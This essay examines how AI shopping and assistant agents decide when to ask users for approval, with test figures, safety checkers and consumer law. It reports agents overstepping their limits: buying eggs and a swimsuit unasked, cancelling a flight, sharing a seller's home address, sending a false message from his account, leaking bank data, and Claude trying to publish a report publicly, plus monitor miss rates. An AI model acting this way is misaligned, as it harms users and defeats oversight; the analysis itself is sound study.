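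Requests for permission and requests for information need different answers. Answering "yes" to "Shall I delete the March copy or the June copy?" doesn't specify which copy to delete. Pochampally gave the same reply to agents' questions, "Yes, go ahead with that action." The agents went ahead 97.5% of the time after simple permission questions, 75% after questions that mixed permission with a request for information, and 33% after questions about timing.

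A set of buttons can avoid this problem if each one describes a complete action, such as "Delete the March copy", "Delete the June copy" and "Keep both". The user can then identify the file and approve or refuse the deletion with one tap. The user also needs a way to type a different answer in case the agent has missed the right option.

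## How current agents decide when to ask, and how often they fail to

Companies that sell AI agents mostly use rougher methods than these calculations. Some train the agent's model to ask before certain kinds of action, some let users choose how much the agent may do without asking, and some have a separate AI model check each action and stop the risky ones. Several current products combine these methods.

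### Training a model to ask

OpenAI trained Operator, the browser agent it released in January 2025, to ask before finalising anything that affects the outside world, such as a purchase or an email. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) explains that the company chose these points by sorting tasks and actions according to how much harm a mistake could do and how easily someone could reverse it. Operator could search for shoes without asking but had to ask before paying for them, and it had to refuse to buy or sell shares.

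The request for approval usually came just before the last click. In one example, a user wanted to delete every email under one Gmail label. Operator selected the emails, then asked whether to proceed with deleting them.

OpenAI first ran Operator without safeguards on 100 prompts that resembled everyday tasks, such as shopping and managing email. Operator made 13 mistakes that caused some nuisance. Users could have reversed eight of them within a few minutes. The other five were harder to reverse or potentially serious: Operator emailed the wrong person, ordered the wrong food, set a medication reminder for the wrong date, and twice removed labels from emails in bulk.

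The medication reminder is a hard case for any rule based on types of action. A designer might well let an agent create reminders without asking, because creating one looks trivial and anyone can delete it. The harm comes later, when somebody trusts the reminder and takes a dose on the wrong day.

With its safeguards in place, Operator asked for confirmation in 92% of the cases where it should have, in a test of 607 tasks covering 20 categories of risky action. OpenAI estimated that these confirmations cut the risk from mistakes by about 90%, which seems too optimistic. A confirmation prevents a mistake only if the agent asks and the user then says no. If Operator asks about 92% of its mistakes, users would have to reject about 98% of those to prevent 90% overall.

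| Catch rate | Mistakes prevented at 92% recall |
|---|---|
| 98% | 90% |
| 90%, as for RoomLine's callers | 83% |
| 13.6%, as for Anthropic's testers | 13% |

Users would therefore have to reject about 98% of the mistakes Operator asked them about. OpenAI doesn't explain its estimate, but it may have counted a mistake as prevented whenever Operator asked. Users would probably catch everyday mistakes more often than the testers did, but the catch rate still matters. A 90% cut would reduce serious mistakes from five in 100 tasks to one in 200, while a 13% cut would leave more than four in 100.

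### Later scores, and what they leave out

In May, OpenAI (2025) reported the same kind of test for a later version of Operator, built on its o3 model. In July, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) did so for ChatGPT agent, which combined Operator's browser with tools for research and running code. The system card also gave new figures for both versions of Operator.

| Model | Recall when first reported | Recall in the July document | Recall for financial transactions |
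|---|---|---|---|
| Operator on GPT-4o | 92% | 90.8% | Not given |
| Operator on o3 | 94% | 92.1% | 100% |
| ChatGPT agent | 91.0% | 91.0% | 100% |

Both Operator models scored one or two points lower in July than in their original reports, so differences this small between models mean little. OpenAI considers 91% an underestimate for ChatGPT agent, because the test wrongly counted many correct responses as failures. If half the failures were scoring errors, the true figure would be about 95%.

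If a long task includes ten actions the agent should ask about, an agent with 91% recall will ask about all ten only 39% of the time, assuming its lapses are independent.

The perfect score on financial transactions is more reassuring, since these are among the actions where failing to ask does the most harm. ChatGPT agent also asked before 99.9% of high-stakes messages and before every change to editing permissions, for example on shared documents. But OpenAI doesn't say how many transactions it tested. If Operator's 607 tasks were split evenly, each category would have about 30. An agent that failed to ask 2% of the time would still get a perfect score on 30 purchases more than half the time.

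Recall also ignores unnecessary questions, so an agent that asked before every click would score 100%.

OpenAI trained its agents to refuse the riskiest tasks instead of asking for approval. ChatGPT agent, the newest of the three models, refused 89% of high-stakes financial tasks, such as transferring money between accounts, while the two versions of Operator refused 92% and 98%. ChatGPT agent may still have asked for confirmation in some of the remaining 11%, which would have left the decision to the user.

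### Keeping the user at the screen

OpenAI added a safeguard called watch mode, which required the user to supervise Operator on websites where a mistake could do more harm, such as email sites. If the user became inactive or left the page, Operator paused until they returned. ChatGPT agent turned watch mode on when its browser was logged in to something sensitive, such as an email or bank account, and kept it on for the rest of the task.

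Watch mode can help when the model fails to ask for approval, because it doesn't rely on the model to recognise a risky moment. But it only checks that somebody is there. A user who is on the phone and occasionally moves the mouse might satisfy it without reading anything. Having to watch also removes much of the reason for using an agent, because a person who watches a ten-minute task saves some effort but no time.

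Dots, the personal agents OpenAI announced in September 2026, keep working after the user leaves. According to *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* (Keverenge, 2026), each Dot has its own cloud computer and browser, can connect to more than 4,000 apps, and asks for approval before sensitive actions. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes two more safeguards: rules users write themselves, and a separate check before a Dot acts.

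Dots run on GPT-6 Astra, which is much newer than the models tested in 2025, so the recall figures from those tests are a poor guide to how often a Dot fails to ask. Late answers are also more common when an agent works overnight, because the right person may not see its question for eight hours.

### Permission levels in ChatGPT

An agent can also let its user make part of the decision in advance. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* describes four permission levels for apps that a user connects to ChatGPT, such as an email account.

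| Level | What ChatGPT may do without asking |
|---|---|
| Always ask | Nothing that reads from or changes the app |
| Allow read actions | Read information |
| Allow low-risk actions | Read information and make changes that the software considers low-risk |
| Allow all actions | Anything the app supports |

Under the standard settings, users can't choose the last level for every app at once, though they may be able to choose it for one app or account. They can also set different levels for two accounts on the same app, so a relaxed setting for a work calendar doesn't have to apply to a personal one.

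"Allow low-risk actions" will probably suit many people, since it avoids constant questions without removing them all. But it leaves the software to decide what counts as low-risk, which is the difficult part. According to OpenAI's guidance, an action may need more review if it can affect another service, expose sensitive information or be hard to undo. Examples include sending a message, making a purchase, changing security settings, and creating, editing or deleting a file.

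That list is broad. If the software treated every edit as higher-risk, someone who asked ChatGPT to correct a company name in 50 documents could have to answer 50 questions. If it made exceptions for minor edits, it would need to detect when a small change matters, such as a new account number on an invoice. Permission levels are easy to understand, but users can't see from the label which edits the software treats as higher-risk.

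ChatGPT's approval prompts may include an "Allow low-risk actions" option. Choosing it approves the action on the screen and future low-risk actions through the same account. This permission is narrower than Apple's 15-minute password window, which covered any in-app purchase, but it has no time limit. A user hurrying to approve one calendar entry may not realise they have also changed a setting.

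The "read" level is also riskier than its name suggests. In *An AI agent sent a stranger to a man's house* (Sataua, 2026), Ebrahim Bagheri of the University of Toronto points out that an agent with access to a credit card account can take in its whole transaction history within seconds, and that there is "no taking back" what it has seen. Lowering the permission level afterwards doesn't disconnect the account from ChatGPT, so the user has to do that separately.

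### Grok Bot's written rules

Grok Bot, an agent from Elon Musk's company xAI, uses an AI model called Auto Review to examine each action before it happens, according to xAI's *Approvals, security, and privacy*. Auto Review lets most actions run and shows the user an approval card for the rest. Users can also write their own rules in ordinary language, with up to 20 that allow actions and 20 that always require Grok Bot to ask, such as "Ask first before sending any external email." If an action matches both kinds of rule, Grok Bot asks.

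These rules work only while Auto Review is on. Suppose a user writes a rule requiring Grok Bot to ask before any purchase, and later turns Auto Review off because it asks too often about something else. Grok Bot then ignores the purchase rule and runs actions without checking them. A safer design would keep enforcing the user's rules even when Auto Review is off, since they are the clearest evidence of what that person cares about.

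Grok Bot can fill in a saved payment card at checkout without a separate approval each time. Auto Review might still stop the purchase, but xAI advises people who want to approve every payment not to save a card. By contrast, an Echo in 2017 required a spoken "yes" for every order, even with none of its optional controls switched on.

Grok Bot follows stricter rules for email it sends from its own address. If the user asks for an email in chat, Grok Bot can send it as soon as Auto Review allows. If a scheduled routine or an incoming message led to the email, Grok Bot saves it as a draft until the user presses "Send". This form of staging depends on how the task started, which software can determine more reliably than whether an email is risky. It also limits what a malicious incoming message could make the agent send.

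Grok Bot doesn't treat silence as consent. An approval card from a conversation stays open until the user answers or sends a new message. A card from background work expires after 30 minutes without an answer, and the action doesn't happen. If the user refuses, Grok Bot won't try that action again, or ask about it, until the user sends another message. If the user is asleep, the agent therefore leaves some work undone rather than making a purchase they haven't approved.

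In a group chat, only the person whose message Grok Bot is answering can approve the action, which prevents a colleague from approving it by mistake. This rule wouldn't have helped in Dallas, because the six-year-old who made the request could also have approved it.

### How Claude's auto mode sorts actions

Claude Code's auto mode goes further than permission levels by replacing most questions to the user with automated decisions. Anthropic says it sorts actions into three tiers.

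1. **No change, or already allowed.** Reading and searching files can't alter anything, so these actions run immediately. So do actions that the user's own narrow rules permit.
2. **Edits inside the project.** These also run immediately, because the user can review them through the project's saved history.
3. **Everything else.** A separate AI model, the checker, examines commands, web requests, changes outside the project and the start of any subagent.

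The middle tier is only as safe as the project's history, which may be incomplete or deleted too.

The checker compares what each action in the last tier would do with more than 20 rules about what to block, including mass deletion, disabling security logs and sending data to a service the user never named. It then looks for exceptions, such as installing software that the project already lists as a requirement. Finally, it considers whether the user authorised the action. Anthropic tells it to treat "can we fix this?" as a question, not an instruction.

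The checker tries to judge an action's effect, even when the command looks harmless. If the agent writes a program to a file and then runs the file, the checker reads the program, which would solve the "python3 setup.py" problem in that case. The checker can't see the contents of files the agent has only downloaded, so Anthropic added a rule against running code from untrusted outside sources.

### The checker's two stages

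The checker first makes a quick yes-or-no decision and is instructed to block if in doubt. Most actions pass. If it flags one, it reviews the same information again and reasons through the case before deciding.

Anthropic tested this on 10,000 actions from its employees' ordinary use of Claude Code, 52 real actions in which the agent had overreached, and 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data.

| | Harmless actions blocked | Real overreaching actions missed | Artificial leaks missed |
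|---|---|---|---|
| Quick decision only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage cut the number of harmless actions the checker blocked from about 850 to 40, but the checker also missed about two and a half times as many overreaching actions.

Whether this tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how often the agent overreaches and how much harm that does. If it overreaches once in 1,000 actions, then over 10,000 actions the second stage would avoid about 800 needless blocks and let through one more overreaching action. That is probably worthwhile for someone editing a personal website, but probably not for someone with access to a hospital's live database.

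The 17% is also uncertain because it represents only nine misses in 52 cases, which is compatible with a true rate of anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic found these cases because an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it later, so the test leaves out any overreach that nobody noticed. The checker might do worse on unnoticed cases if they are harder to recognise.

Anthropic also had Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, test the checker by inserting artificial attacks into real coding sessions. Anthropic then improved the checker, mainly by giving it more information, such as whether a code repository was public. On attacks Anthropic hadn't seen, the improved checker caught about half of those the old one missed, and missed about 2% of those the old one caught. Over all of Apollo's attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The 7% applies to deliberate attacks, so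 it doesn't replace the 17% for ordinary overreach.

### What happens after a block

When Auto Review in Grok Bot won't allow an action, it asks the user. Claude's checker usually sends the refusal back to the agent with a reason, and the agent looks for a safer way to do the job, so the user may never hear about it. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code returns to asking the user for approval, or stops if there is no user to ask.

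This makes the checker's mistakes much less disruptive. Safety Sentry, the small model from the previous section, would interrupt a person each time it wrongly flagged a harmless action. When Claude's checker wrongly blocks one, the agent usually just tries again. The best argument for the design may be that it saves the user's attention for cases where the agent is stuck.

When an agent's first approach fails, it may try a worse one. In one case at Anthropic, an upload to an internal drive failed, so Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site. Auto mode blocked this and asked the user what to do. An agent needs the most supervision when it has left the expected plan to get around an obstacle, because it then has a reason to take unusual steps.

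Anthropic designed the checker never to approve sending code or passwords to an untrusted outside destination, even if the user requests it. To send them anyway, the user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. This protects against hasty instructions as well as misbehaving agents, though it will annoy anyone with a legitimate reason to share the data.

### From coding to other Claude apps

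On October 22, 2026, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default the following week for new sessions in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans. It said it had used its test results to strengthen auto mode across its products, but that the data in its article applied only to Claude Code.

Those error rates may not carry over to email, calendars and shopping. A coding project has clear boundaries and usually a history that lets the user reverse an edit. An inbox contains messages from strangers, and the user can't take back a sent reply. The checker also has to judge different things, such as whether "sort out dinner with Sam" authorises a booking with a $50 deposit. Anthropic's 52 cases of overreach came from employees using a coding agent, so they are weak evidence of how often the checker would judge such requests correctly.

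Permission for ordinary tasks is often implied. A user who asks an assistant to arrange dinner with Sam probably expects it to message Sam, but may not expect it to mention that the user is free because their partner is in hospital. A checker enforcing a rule against disclosing private information would catch this only if it knew that Sam hadn't already heard.

### Searches that became purchases

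Tests with known right answers can measure how often an agent fails to ask. User reports are less systematic, but they show what the agent did instead. In February 2025, the *Washington Post* columnist Geoffrey Fowler reported that Operator had bought a dozen eggs for $31 without asking for approval, when he had only asked it to find cheap ones. With a recall of 92%, Operator would have skipped about one necessary question in 12, so a case like this was likely to turn up soon after release. OpenAI's 100% score for financial transactions came three months later, with a different model.

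This was a different failure from the 72 eggs that Landymore described, since Matt Smith apparently checked out that cart himself.

A swimsuit order from autumn 2026 seems closer to Fowler's case. *ШІ-агенти зливають особисті дані та купують без дозволу* (2026), from the Ukrainian news site InternetUA, describes a woman who wanted an agent to find a replacement for a swimsuit she had returned. According to the article, the agent used money from the earlier refund to order one without asking her, bypassing the usual confirmation step. The account is second-hand and doesn't name the agent, so it is hard to know whether the agent skipped its own request for approval or a step on the shop's website.

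A safeguard that activates when an agent uses a bank card might not activate for a purchase made with store credit, although the customer loses the same amount. Rules about spending should cover anything with monetary value, including store credit, gift cards and loyalty points.

Travel and restaurant bookings have produced similar complaints. Direct Message News' *A 23-year-old's AI assistant is now seeking a valuation near Lufthansa's* (2026) reports that Instinct, a new AI assistant, cancelled a user's flight in the middle of a query, made reservations that users hadn't authorised, and incurred a $200 restaurant no-show fee. The cancelled flight is probably the most serious, because a replacement seat may cost much more or may not exist.

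Fowler and the swimsuit shopper had asked for a search, and the agent apparently went on to buy, as shoppers often do. Companies could prevent this without making the agent ask more questions. When a user asks an agent to find something, the software could block payment until the user picks a product. The agent then couldn't buy the eggs even if its model failed to ask. A request such as "get me some eggs" would still be ambiguous, so the agent would need to clarify it or put the eggs in a cart.

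### The keyboard sale

In late September 2026, Matt Robb, who reviews consumer technology in Toronto, let Meta's agent Muse handle the sale of a computer keyboard on Facebook Marketplace. Within a day, a buyer was outside his house late at night. Sataua reports that Muse had accepted the buyer's offer and given out Robb's home address without his knowledge. When the buyer arrived, Muse sent the message "Yep, I'm here!" from Robb's account, also without his knowledge.

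Jumali (2026), in the Indonesian report *Muse AI Meta Bagikan Alamat Rumah Pengguna, Ini yang Terjadi*, traces the disclosure of Robb's address to a misinterpreted permission setting. Robb may have agreed to something broad, such as letting Muse deal with buyers, without realising that this included sharing the address. Or Muse may have applied the setting more broadly than Robb intended. In either case, Muse seems to have relied on an earlier permission instead of asking before it shared the address.

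One permission covered three very different actions here. Robb could have apologized and backed out of the agreed price, but nobody could make the buyer forget the address. The message about being home was false. Muse should have had to check with Robb or say that it didn't know, because asking permission isn't the right remedy when an agent invents facts about where its user is.

Asking Robb a question such as "Give this buyer your home address for a pickup tonight?" would be a better safeguard than banning the agent from sharing addresses, which would make it nearly useless for selling things that buyers pick up. If answering takes ten seconds and Robb's time is worth $30 an hour, the question costs him about 8 cents. Even if there were only a 1 in 1,000 chance that he would object, asking would be worthwhile if avoiding the mistake was worth more than about $83 to him. Most people would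 surely pay that much to keep a stranger from turning up unexpectedly at night.

ChatGPT should have stopped this disclosure at any permission level below "Allow all actions", since OpenAI lists both sending messages and sharing sensitive personal information as higher-risk. That assumes the software recognised a home address as sensitive during an ordinary sale. Grok Bot can add a warning to its approval cards when an action would share data outside the chat, which is what Robb most needed to know.

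### A bank summary in the wrong chat

Soon afterwards, Grok Bot exposed the bank balances and spending of Shane Mac, a chief executive, in his company's Slack, a workplace messaging service, according to Ancell's October report, *Grok Bot leaks CEO’s bank data across company Slack* (2026). The leak happened after several agents shared one cloud computer. InternetUA attributes it to confusion between two chat names. Both explanations may be correct, since the shared computer could have given the agent access to the financial details and the similar names could have led it to share them with the wrong audience.

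All of a user's Grok Bots still share one computer, including its files and logged-in accounts, so xAI tells users not to rely on separate bots to keep information apart. Someone who creates one bot for personal finances and another for work could easily assume the two are separate.

An approval card could have prevented the leak, but only if it showed who could read the post, for example "Post your bank balances where everyone at the company can read them?"

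## The law on mistaken orders and who pays for them

When an agent orders the wrong thing, the loss can fall on the user, the shop, the bank or the company that made the agent. Laws older than AI agents divide some of these losses, often according to whether the buyer had a chance to confirm or correct the order, but they mostly assume that a person was there to do so.

### Escaping an error under US law

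The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act is a 1999 model law that nearly every US state has adopted. Under the Act, two computer programs can make a binding contract even if no person reviewed the terms. An order also counts as a person's own act when their software places it. The official comments give the example of a computer programmed to reorder stock. A user therefore can't usually get out of an order just because an agent placed it.

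Section 10 makes an exception for some mistakes, and the West Virginia Legislature's *§39A-1-10. Effect of change or error* sets it out as state law. An individual who makes an error while dealing with someone else's automated system can cancel the order if the system gave them no chance to prevent or correct it. To cancel, they must report the error promptly, follow reasonable instructions for returning the goods, and not have used or benefited from them. A seller can't remove this right in its terms and conditions.

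A seller can avoid such cancellations by showing a confirmation screen, according to the official comments. Alexa's "Should I order it?" probably has the same effect. Section 10 would have done little to help the Neitzels in Dallas, because Alexa apparently asked before ordering and the family had eaten some of the cookies.

The outcome under section 10 depends on whether the system offered a chance to correct the error, even if people rarely use it. Anthropic's testers had such a chance each time and still approved 86% of the dangerous commands. The Act therefore gives sellers a good reason to add a confirmation screen, but little reason to make it easy for users to judge what they are approving.

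A misheard "yes" raises a different problem, because the law attributes an order to a person only if it was that person's act. If a television supplied both the request and the "yes", the account holder did nothing to place the order. Proving this might be hard, since the seller's log would show an ordinary order. Requiring a spoken code for purchases would make it harder still, because the Act allows security procedures as evidence of who acted.

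### When the buyer's own agent makes the error

Section 10 fits a person who types 1,000 into a shop's form when they meant 100. Suppose instead that someone asks an AI agent for 100 envelopes and it orders 1,000.

This right covers only an error "made by the individual". According to the official comments, that means a human error, and an error by an electronic agent is a "system error" that falls under other rules. The user could still argue that the Act treats their software's acts as their own, so the agent's error is theirs too. Nevada's version, in Public.Law's *NRS 719.270 Effect of change or error*, omits "by the individual", which gives a buyer there a somewhat better argument.

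Even in Nevada, the shop would usually win, because its checkout page showed the quantity before the final click. Only the agent saw that page, but the shop couldn't easily have known that.

Another part of section 10 looks more promising for the user. If the buyer and seller have agreed on a security procedure for detecting changes or errors, and only one of them follows it, that party can escape an error the procedure would have caught. In the comments' example, a buyer's own computer system turns an order for 100 items into one for 1,000, much like the agent's mistake. A signed record of the user's limits could plausibly serve as the procedure. If the shop had agreed to check the record and didn't, the user might be able to cancel the order.

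Without such an agreement, the general law of mistake applies. It helps a buyer most when the seller had reason to know that something was wrong. An order for 1,000 envelopes from a private household might give the seller such a reason, but an order for a coat in the wrong size almost certainly wouldn't.

### What EU law requires before an order

The EU's e-commerce directive of 2000 requires online sellers to give consumers an effective way to find and correct input errors before they order. It leaves the penalties to national law. As in the US, a shop can probably meet this duty with an ordinary review page, even if an agent clicks straight past it.

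The Consumer Rights Directive (European Union, 2022, consolidated text) is stricter. Directly before the consumer orders, the seller must clearly display the product's main characteristics, the total price and the length of any continuing contract. The consumer must also explicitly acknowledge that ordering obliges them to pay. If ordering involves a button, its label must read "order with obligation to pay" or something equally clear. If the seller breaks the rule on acknowledgement, the order doesn't bind the consumer.

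Courts in Munich have not applied this rule uniformly. The local court, Amtsgericht München (2025), publicised a 2023 judgment that no valid contract existed between a travel company and a customer who had clicked "Jetzt kaufen" ("buy now"), so the company had to refund €2,692.30. But the higher regional court, OLG München (2026), refused to apply the rule to someone who had visited an online shop to buy a car, since it was obvious that clicking "order" would cost money.

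That reasoning is awkward to apply to agents. Geoffrey Fowler asked Operator only to search for eggs, but it bought some, and to the shop it looked like a customer who had come to buy.

The directive requires less information in media with little space or time, a rule that would seem to suit voice. The seller must still give the main characteristics of the product or service, its identity, the total price, the right of withdrawal and the length of any continuing contract. Adding the seller's name and "you can return it within 14 days" to Alexa's toothpaste question would take a few seconds.

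### The right to withdraw

EU consumers can withdraw from most online purchases within 14 days without giving a reason. For goods, the period starts on delivery. If the seller never mentions the right, the consumer gets another 12 months. The seller must refund the price and the cost of standard delivery, but the consumer usually pays to send the goods back.

This right could correct many of an agent's mistakes, but it has exceptions for several things people commonly ask agents to buy.

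| What the agent bought | Can the consumer withdraw? |
|---|---|
| An ordinary coat | Yes, within 14 days of delivery |
| A shirt with a name embroidered on it | No, because it is personalised |
| 72 eggs | Probably not, because they spoil |
| A hotel room for a fixed date | No |
| A downloaded film | Not once the download starts, if the consumer agreed to this and acknowledged losing the right |

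For the last exception, an agent should ask the user for separate approval before ticking the box that waives withdrawal, because it could easily treat the box as a routine step in getting the film.

A 2023 amendment makes withdrawing easier by requiring online sellers to provide a prominent function labelled "withdraw from contract here", or something equally clear, throughout the withdrawal period (European Union, 2023). The consumer identifies the order, then presses a second button to confirm the withdrawal, and the seller sends an acknowledgement with the date and time.

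According to K&L Gates' *New EU Withdrawal Button Requirement* (2026), the rule took effect on 19 June 2026 through national laws in all member states. That may overstate their readiness, since Lexgo reported as the date approached that Belgium had not yet passed its law.

### The Dash button judgment

The closest legal test of ordering without a screen involved Amazon's Dash button, a small wireless button that customers could stick to a coffee machine or washing machine. According to OLG München's *IPRspr 2019-34* (2019), the customer connected the button through an app and chose a product, and the app displayed the price and quantity. One press then ordered the product, even with the phone switched off.

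A consumer association in North Rhine-Westphalia sued Amazon over its Dash Button and won in March 2018, then won again on appeal in January 2019. The headnotes in OLG München's *Unzulässigkeit des Angebots eines "Dash Buttons" für Bestellungen bei Amazon* (2019) give two main reasons: the button had no label stating the obligation to pay, and customers didn't get the product's essential characteristics and total price directly before ordering. Germany's federal court rejected Amazon's attempt to appeal further in October 2020.

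Amazon did provide the missing information at other times, but Stadler and Königseder explain that the first court gave no weight to the details shown during set-up or the notification sent after each order. Amazon also lost even though, according to SVLAW, customers could cancel free of charge in the app within 15 minutes. A US judge had similarly refused to accept generous refunds as an excuse in the case over children's in-app purchases.

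After the first ruling, the German industry association Bitkom complained in *Neue digitale Geschäftsmodelle im Handel brauchen einen innovationsfreundlichen Rechtsrahmen* (2018) that the law was too inflexible for new digital business models. The complaint is reasonable for someone who buys the same coffee capsules every month and knows what they cost. But Amazon's terms warned that the price, delivery cost and seller could change between orders, so customers pressing the button didn't know how much they were agreeing to pay.

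The court also struck out those terms and one that let Amazon send a substitute. According to the news report *Court orders Amazon to end Wi-Fi button purchases in Germany* (2019), the substitute could even be a different brand, but the clause in the headnotes allowed only a similar product of the same brand.

A voice assistant that states the product and total price before asking for a "yes" does better than the Dash button at informing the buyer. It is less clear whether it does better on labelling, because a spoken "yes" has no label. "Do you want to order this and pay €5.99?" would be safer than "Should I order it?"

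Companies whose agents buy while the user is away are in a weaker legal position. Amazon's Auto Buy, for example, may place an order months after the customer sets it up. If the order legally happens then, the Munich reasoning suggests that information shown at set-up comes too early and a notice with 24 hours to cancel comes too late. Amazon could reply that the customer places a conditional order at set-up, with the product and highest price on the screen. That argument seems reasonable for one named product, but it is much weaker for an instruction such as "buy me a raincoat for under €80", which leaves the agent to choose the product.

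### Recording what the user authorised

In September 2025, Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), designed to let agents prove to shops and payment companies what their users have authorised. The current version, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, uses two digitally signed records. A Checkout Mandate covers what the agent is buying, and a Payment Mandate covers the payment.

If the user is present, a purchase works like this.

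1. The shop sends the agent a signed copy of the cart.
2. The agent passes the details to a "trusted surface", a screen that runs on ordinary code instead of a language model. The user reads the order there and signs it.
3. The company that holds the user's card details checks the Payment Mandate and releases a payment credential.
4. The shop checks that the Checkout Mandate matches the cart it sent, and returns a receipt.

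If the user will be away, they sign a permission beforehand that sets limits. The agent then signs the purchase with its own key, and the shop and payment companies check it against those limits. AP2 recommends that the permission expire as soon as the task allows. The agent can't use it for a second purchase unless the first was rejected.

How much this helps depends on what the limits contain. If the user signed "raincoat, medium, up to $80", the shop's software should reject a large. If they signed only "raincoat, up to $80", a large passes every check, and the records support the shop in a dispute. The agent drafts the limits and can leave out the size if it misunderstands the request, so the user has to notice the omission before signing.

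AP2 also specifies how to check the records during a dispute, but leaves the rules for resolving one "outside the scope". Fortune gives the example of a user who asks an agent to find a shirt for under $30 but not to buy it, and the agent buys one anyway. The shop has a record of an order from the user's account, the AI company has the instruction not to buy, and the payment service has the charge. All three records may be accurate, but nothing connects the charge to what the user asked for.

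A shop that required an AP2 mandate should have refused that order, because the user never signed one. The example is a better criticism of standing access, where an agent keeps a valid login from weeks earlier, than of AP2. But even complete records would not settle whether the user, the shop, the bank or the AI company should pay for the shirt.

The AI AGENT Act, which Senator Mark Warner introduced in the US Senate in July 2026, would address part of the evidence problem. The bill would generally require agents acting for users to keep real-time records. It would also have the US standards agency identify or develop ways to verify that a user gave an agent authority. It would not expressly require records that link the companies involved.

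GLEIF (2026) argues that existing law can already allocate liability and that the main need is for practical proof of authority. GLEIF is a foundation that manages an identification system for organisations, so it has an interest in that conclusion. Even with such proof, everyone in the raincoat case could agree on what the user signed and still disagree about who should pay.

### Whether giving an agent a card authorises its purchases

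Banks usually have to cover much of the loss when a thief uses a customer's card. In the US, they may not have to when an AI agent buys something by mistake, because the purchase may not count as unauthorised. The Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978 limits consumers' losses from unauthorised electronic payments, such as those from a debit card. But according to the Consumer Bankers Association's *Agentic AI Payments* (2026), a consumer who gives a card or its details to another person may be liable for purchases they never intended that person to make.

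On this reading, even telling an agent "do not buy it" might not protect someone if the agent already has their card. The association represents banks, which would otherwise bear more of these losses. The exception also refers to "another person", and whether software counts as one is debatable. In January 2026 the association noted that federal regulators had issued no guidance specific to agent payments, and it expected no immediate change in the law.

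Warnings to consumers have since become more direct. In October, KSL's *Your AI can shop for you* reported that Bank of America, Capital One, ING and other banks were urging people to be careful about the permissions they give shopping agents. A user who authorises an agent to buy may have to pay even if it misunderstands them. Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?* gave similar advice in November, comparing an agent to someone who borrows a credit card and buys the wrong thing.

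The major card networks voluntarily give cardholders more protection than federal law requires. They promise no liability for unauthorised transactions and offer extra rights to a chargeback, in which the bank reverses a disputed payment. The no-liability promise is little help if handing over the card counts as authorising the transaction.

American Express has a scheme that covers mistakes by AI agents. According to CX Network's *American Express and Visa put their money on agentic commerce*, the scheme applies to purchases by registered agents, so an unregistered agent that types a card number into a checkout page probably wouldn't qualify. Kiplinger found no other credit card provider with similar protection.

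Common rules for the card industry are at an early stage. Digital Transactions' *EMVCo's Effort to Reinforce Trust in Card-Based Agentic Commerce* (2026) describes a draft framework from EMVCo, a card standards body, for purchases where the user's intent "needs to be managed over time". EMVCo asked for comments by the end of September.

How an agent pays may matter as much as what it buys. The Consumer Bankers Association warns that, to cut costs, agents may use newer payment systems that might not have the same protections, such as stablecoins (digital tokens tied to a currency). An agent could save its user a dollar in fees but give up the user's right to dispute a $300 purchase. An approval request should therefore include the payment method whenever it affects that right.

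Kiplinger also recommends giving the agent a separate account with a small balance. If the account holds $100 and can't be overdrawn, the agent can't lose more than $100 from it, though this doesn't settle who is liable.

### An agent buys the wrong size

Suppose a user asks an agent for a medium raincoat and it orders a large. The coat costs 70 dollars or euros, standard delivery costs 5 and return postage costs 8. The shop's checkout page correctly described the coat as a large.

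Liability for a mistaken order depends first on who made the mistake. If the agent ordered a medium and the shop sent a large, the shop has to put it right under either system. A signed copy of the order would quickly show who made the mistake. The table assumes that the agent did.

| | US | EU |
|---|---|---|
| Cancelling because of the error | Unlikely, since the checkout page gave a chance to correct it | Unlikely, for the same reason |
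| Returning the coat | Depends on the shop's policy | A right for 14 days after delivery |
| Disputing the card payment | Weak, unless the card covers agents' mistakes | Rarely needed, because the shop must refund |
| Money lost | 75 if the shop takes no returns, 13 if it refunds only the coat, nothing if returns are free and it refunds delivery | 8, or nothing if the shop pays the postage |

The EU buyer could still lose more through the agent's other choices. If the agent picked express delivery for 12, the shop could keep the extra 7, provided the consumer had "expressly opted" for it. It is arguable whether an agent's click meets that condition. If the coat was made to measure, the buyer would have no right to withdraw and could lose the full price.

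These differences affect when the agent should ask. With 4 added for the buyer's time, a wrong coat costs the EU buyer about 12, compared with at least 75 for an American who can't return it. If the agent gets the size wrong 5% of the time and users catch 90% of the mistakes, asking saves an average of 0.54 in the EU and 3.38 in the US. Both are more than the 0.25 we assume a question costs the user, so the agent should ask in both places. If users catch only 13.6% of the mistakes, asking saves 0.08 and 0.51, so the agent should ask only the American.
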